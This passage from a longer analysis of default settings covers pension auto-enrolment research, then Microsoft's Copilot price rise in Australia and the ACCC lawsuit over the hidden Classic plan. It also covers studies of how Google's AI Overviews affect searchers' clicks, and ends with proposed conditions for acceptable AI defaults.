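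Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck take another approach in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They start with people who would make the same choice whatever the default. Madrian and Shea's figures can serve as a rough example, if the two groups of employees were otherwise alike and nobody joined or left merely to defy the default:

- 49% saved even when they had to sign up, so they seem to want to save.
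- 14% did not save even when the company enrolled them, so they seem not to want to.
- The remaining 37% did whatever the default was.

Of the 63% whose choice did not depend on the default, 78% (49 ÷ 63) wanted to save. If the other 37% have the same preferences, automatic enrolment suits 78% of the staff. But their preferences may differ, because the default had the greatest effect on low earners, who may have more pressing uses for the money. If only 40% of the 37% want to save, automatic enrolment suits about 64% of the staff. Without any assumption about their preferences, the share could be anywhere from 49% to 86%. Goldin and Reck show how to adjust for differences that researchers can observe, such as pay and age, though people may also differ in ways that the records don't show.

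This approach works best for a yes-or-no decision, and it assumes that people who ignore the default know what is good for them. Choosing among many contribution rates is harder. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022), Goldin and Reck find that the best policy depends on whether people stay at the default because switching is a real burden or because they are making a mistake. If switching is a burden, the company should pick the rate that the fewest people will want to change. If people stay by mistake, it may do better to get them to choose for themselves, even by setting a default that nobody likes.

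Companies can predict a default's effects more easily than they can judge whether those effects are good. In *How to choose a default*, Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) model choices between ordered options, such as contribution rates. The model's main input is the share of people who would pick each rate without a default. A company can use it to find the default that raises average contributions the most, but must judge separately whether higher contributions would be good for its staff.

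### Requiring people to choose

An employer could avoid much of this difficulty by making every new employee tick "yes" or "no". In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues studied a large American company that did this, giving new staff 30 days to return a form. Three months after starting work, employees who had to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to be saving than those who could sign up whenever they liked. Without the required choice, the share of employees saving took about 30 months to reach the same level.

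Requiring people to choose by a deadline keeps them from putting off the decision, and their answers are better evidence of what they want than silence is. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring a choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. When people understand little about the decision, a well-chosen default is better, because having to guess gives them little independence.

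The requirement also has to be enforced. Massachusetts asked people to choose a plan as well, but after it suspended automatic enrolment, those who didn't answer went without insurance, so the default was in effect no coverage. An employer can chase a new employee for a form, but a state agency may have only an old address.

Britain's voucher combined parental choice with a default. Parents could choose an account for their child, and they opened 72% of the accounts. HMRC then opened accounts by default for children whose parents had not responded. This let willing parents decide, while children whose parents did not respond still received an account. Other programmes could do the same wherever an agency can identify the people who qualify.

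Sunstein replies in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that forcing people to decide can itself be paternalistic. Some people would prefer to leave the choice of fund to an expert, and a compulsory form overrides that preference. Adding a third box, "choose for me", with the rate and fund printed beside it, could meet most of this objection. An employee who ticks it gets the same rate and fund as one who never opened the envelope, but she has agreed to them.

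## AI features switched on without asking

Software companies can also enrol people automatically, by adding AI to products those people already use. Nobody has to hear of the feature, apply for it or take a course. Microsoft did this with its office software for home users and raised the price at the same time. Google added AI to its search engine at no charge and reached far more people.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

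Microsoft 365 Personal and Family are subscriptions that include Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to both plans in Australia and announced that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, later sued Microsoft. The yearly prices below, in Australian dollars, come from the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*.

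| Plan | Old price | New price, with Copilot | "Classic" version, without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $109 | $159 | $109 |
| Family | $139 | $179 | $139 |

The Classic plans let subscribers keep their existing features at their existing price. Microsoft told subscribers about the change in a blog post and two e-mails, none of which mentioned Classic. To find it, a customer had to open the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

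The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. In January 2025, Microsoft e-mailed them that AI features were coming and that the price would rise to $159. A few days before the renewal date, it e-mailed again to say it would charge them the new price unless they cancelled. They did nothing, and Microsoft charged them.

In its October 2025 lawsuit, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers into thinking they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel, and that it deliberately hid the third option. According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, the regulator told the court that this "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration and increased pricing". If all 2.7 million had annual plans and stayed with Copilot, they would together pay $108 million to $135 million more each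 year.

Reaching the Classic plan took only a few clicks, but the word "cancel" would put people off. Someone who keeps years of documents in Microsoft's online storage may fear losing access to them, and has no reason to run that risk if they don't know that the next page offers a cheaper plan.

### Microsoft's apology and its defence

On 6 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers and conceded that it "could have been clearer". It e-mailed them about Classic and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched by 31 December. As with the original change, subscribers who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan, and they got no refund. Willing (2025) reports in *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* that the refund process also had glitches.

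Microsoft filed a defence after apologising, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks. Microsoft admits that neither the e-mails nor the blog post mentioned Classic, but denies that they had to. It argues that new features are "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot was part of what customers had signed up for. It also calls Classic a retention offer, a deal that a company offers only to customers who are about to leave.

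Companies do make such offers. OpenAI reportedly gave some Indian customers a cheaper ChatGPT plan once they began to cancel. But a retention offer is normally a discount the customer had no reason to expect. Classic was the existing service at the existing price, and anyone deciding whether to accept a 45% increase would want to know they could keep it.

The first argument is better because people who pay for software by the year expect it to change, and Microsoft had not raised these prices in Australia for about a decade, apart from currency adjustments. That may justify adding Copilot and even charging more, but it doesn't justify leaving out the alternative, which is also Maddocks' main criticism.

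Microsoft also points to a blog post and a support article from January 2025, which explained that subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time. Customers who read them had fair warning. But in the ACCC's example, the second e-mail, sent three months later, still didn't mention Classic, although it was the message most likely to reach someone about to be charged.

Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to win. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026, so the allegation of deliberate concealment remains unproven.

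In June, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice by moving them to a more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reports that the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year in Britain with Copilot and £59.99 without. The CMA says in *Microsoft* (2026) that it has made no finding, and promises an update by the end of the year.

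### AI summaries in Google search

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places on many of its search pages, usually above the links. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put their audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* still reported that figure in October 2026. AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, had passed one billion, and Google has since joined the two into one search experience.

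No other free AI service in these chapters comes near that reach, but the figure doesn't measure how many people claimed the service. A woman who types "pharmacy open Sunday" into Google is trying to find a pharmacy. She hasn't asked for an AI answer, and she may scroll past it without using it.

Pichai did not define a monthly user. If seeing one summary in a month is enough to count as one, almost everyone who searches will count. In the two American studies described below, summaries appeared in 18% of searches in March 2025 and 42% in early 2026. If each search has an 18% chance of producing a summary, a person who makes ten searches a month has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. At 42%, the chance is over 99%.

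Searchers have had only limited control over the summaries. When Google launched them in the United States in May 2024, it also introduced a "Web" filter that shows only links. The filter let people avoid the summaries, but they had to select it for each search.

### What people do when a summary appears

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a January 2026 experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. The experiment's figures cover only searches for which Google would have shown a summary.

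| | With a summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing study: clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Browsing study: ended the session there | 26% | 16% |
| Experiment: clicks on ordinary results per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |

In the browsing study, people clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. The study can't show that summaries caused the other differences, because Google shows summaries for particular kinds of search, such as questions, though the differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this. They collected the search pages in April, weeks after people had seen them, so they may have misjudged which searches had produced a summary.

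The experiment removes both doubts. Summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38%, or by 39.8% in the revised figures that Agarwal and Sen give in ProMarket, an economics publication. People who went two weeks without summaries generally did not notice that anything was missing. In a survey at the end, they were as satisfied with their searches as people who had seen summaries, and found information as easily.

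So summaries change what people do without making them noticeably happier with search. A summary that saves someone ten seconds is still useful, even if they have forgotten it by the time they answer a survey. The participants, who take online studies for money and used Chrome on a computer, may be better than most people at finding things on the web.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people use AI summaries. Someone who reads a summary, learns what they wanted and closes the browser has used AI, but they look the same in browsing data as someone who gave up.

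The effect also depends on what a company builds. In late 2024, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers above the search results on its own website with 37,561 readers. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles, and the newspaper had good reason to design answers that led readers to them. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. However, the test ran during the final weeks of a presidential election, so their searches may have been unusual.

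### How many people switch AI off

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published how many people turn its AI features off or avoid them. The best evidence comes from a third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, who had a browser extension that sent every Google search to AI Mode. Many of them dropped out, and many others installed extra software to get around the change. Those who stayed were less satisfied and found the information worse, according to MediaCat's *Study*.

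This default was much harsher than Google's own because it replaced ordinary search altogether, so it can't show how many people would switch off a summary. But it does show that some people will go to considerable trouble to avoid AI when it gets in their way. Pichai's claim that people love AI Mode may also be true, if they like it for questions they choose to ask it and dislike it for finding a shop's opening hours.

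Microsoft could supply a better figure, because it knows how many Australians took Classic after an e-mail told them about it. Even that number would understate how many preferred the old plan, because some will have missed the e-mail or put off replying, and others may have wanted the old price but not a version that might stop receiving new features.

### What the default achieves

Defaults are an extremely effective way to reach people. Malta's free subscription reached about 6% of those eligible in its first six months, and 17% of the Chinese hospital's patients used a chatbot offered through a link. Google's AI summaries, by contrast, require no account, and searchers don't have to believe beforehand that AI is worth trying. The retired carpenter who would never take a two-hour course will see a summary the next time he looks up a part for his boiler.

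It also removes an obstacle that the students in Tennessee still faced. They had to ask their AI tutor for help and rarely did, whereas Google writes its summary in response to a search the person was making anyway.

By contrast, a subscriber can pay for Copilot all year and never open it, so Microsoft's default guarantees access and payment but not use.

Summaries may also reach the people least likely to sign up for AI. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that summaries reduced clicks more among older users, perhaps because older people rely on them more. Reaching these people is good only if the summaries are right. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, in which AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. Someone who thinks they are reading search results has less reason to check them than someone who chose to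 ask a chatbot and may know that it makes mistakes.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose 1,000 people have the Personal plan, and Copilot is worth $80 a year to 300 of them and $10 a year to the other 700. If Microsoft adds Copilot for free, everyone gains, and the total gain is $31,000 a year. If Microsoft adds it and raises the price by $50 a year, and everyone stays, the 300 gain a total of $9,000 a year but the 700 lose $28,000.

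Now suppose that Microsoft keeps everyone on the old plan and offers Copilot for an extra $50. Even if 100 of the 300 never get round to adding it, the other 200 gain $6,000 and nobody loses. An AI feature that costs extra should therefore be off until the customer asks for it. Microsoft would earn much less, but mainly because it would no longer collect $50 from each of the 700 people who value Copilot at only $10.

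Searchers pay nothing for Google's summaries, but the websites that supply the information bear the cost. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's AI features send websites billions of clicks a week, but the experiment suggests that websites would get more without the summaries. PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study* adds that the extra visits showed as much engagement as the rest, so the summaries were not merely filtering out idle clicks. If websites can no longer afford to publish good answers, searchers will eventually suffer too.

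Data use is a stronger objection to Copilot than to search summaries. Google receives the search whether or not it writes a summary, while an assistant inside Word may handle private letters. Microsoft has promised not to train Copilot on people's content and prompts, according to Startup Daily's *ACCC sues Microsoft, alleging it misled 2.7 million Australians*. Some people may still not want an AI system to process their letters at all. The widower who declined a free assistant because he feared a leak would now find one in the program he uses to write letters, though nobody had asked him whether he wanted it.

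Both companies describe their defaults as good for users. Microsoft said in its apology that it added AI "in response to the demand for advanced AI tools". If demand was strong, telling customers about the plan without AI would have cost the company little. Pichai says that people who use Google's AI features search more, and reports that search revenue rose by 17% in a year. In the experiment, however, people searched just as often without summaries. People with more questions may both search more and see more AI, or new habits may take longer than two weeks to form.

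A company that sets a default to raise its revenue is not being paternalistic, because it is not aiming at the user's good. Microsoft also cannot defend what it did in Australia as libertarian paternalism, which requires a way to opt out that people can find.

### The same default from a public body

A benefits agency could put an AI summary above the Pension Credit rules on its website. The agency has no subscription to sell, and many of its readers struggle with long official pages. Shorter text helped more Americans claim their tax credit, so a good summary might raise take-up without anyone signing up for AI. On these grounds, the agency's default would be easier to defend than Google's.

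In other ways a public body should meet a higher standard. A searcher who dislikes Google's summaries can use another search engine, but a pensioner can get Pension Credit only from the government, and an error could cost her £2,600 a year. The agency should check the summary against its own rules and take responsibility for it, so that someone who loses money by relying on it can get the decision corrected. It should also keep people's questions away from fraud investigators, or some of those with the most to gain will be afraid to ask.

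A public body could not defend pricing like Copilot's. A council, for example, could not add £25 to every household's bill for an AI assistant and then mention a way to avoid the charge only to residents who had started to cancel their bin collection.

### Conditions for an acceptable AI default

The two cases suggest four conditions.

1. **Notice.** The provider tells people what is changing before it affects them, and lists every option. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* advises companies to state whether the existing service can continue without the new features.
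2. **Easy exit.** People can turn the feature off once, in an obvious place, and it stays off.
3. **No charge.** Nobody pays for the feature unless they have asked for it.
4. **An equal non-AI route.** People who decline AI can still do the same task at the same price, without a worse service or a much longer wait.

| Condition | Copilot in Australia | Google's AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partly. The e-mails announced Copilot and the price but left out Classic. | Partly. People can see the summary, but nobody asked them first. |
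| Easy exit | No. Classic was behind the cancel button. | Partly. At launch, people could filter summaries out one search at a time. |
| No charge | No, once the subscription renewed. | Yes, for searchers. |
| Equal non-AI route | No. Classic was temporary and might not get new features. | Mostly. The links are still there, usually below the summary. |

From January 2025, Microsoft also let subscribers switch Copilot off. But doing so did not move them to the cheaper plan, so they could still be paying for an assistant they had disabled.

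The fourth condition, the most demanding, amounts to a right to a non-AI route. Its best justification is that some people have good reasons to refuse AI, such as wanting to keep their letters private, and should not lose an ordinary service for refusing. It need not forbid background AI such as spam filters. It also can't oblige every company to maintain an old product forever, since customers of a small note-taking app, for example, can move to another one.

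The right should be stronger where leaving is harder, so it is strongest for public services. It also applies to some extent to Microsoft, because people depend on these programs and, as the ACCC points out, have few substitutes. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the non-AI plan on sale, with security updates, long enough for people to move their files elsewhere.

Microsoft could easily have added a sentence to each e-mail telling customers that they could keep their current plan for $109, and would stay on it unless they chose Copilot. Google could add a permanent off switch for its search summaries, show it to a million randomly chosen searchers and publish how many use it. If most left the summaries on after seeing the switch, that would be far better evidence that people want them than a count of everyone who has seen a summary.
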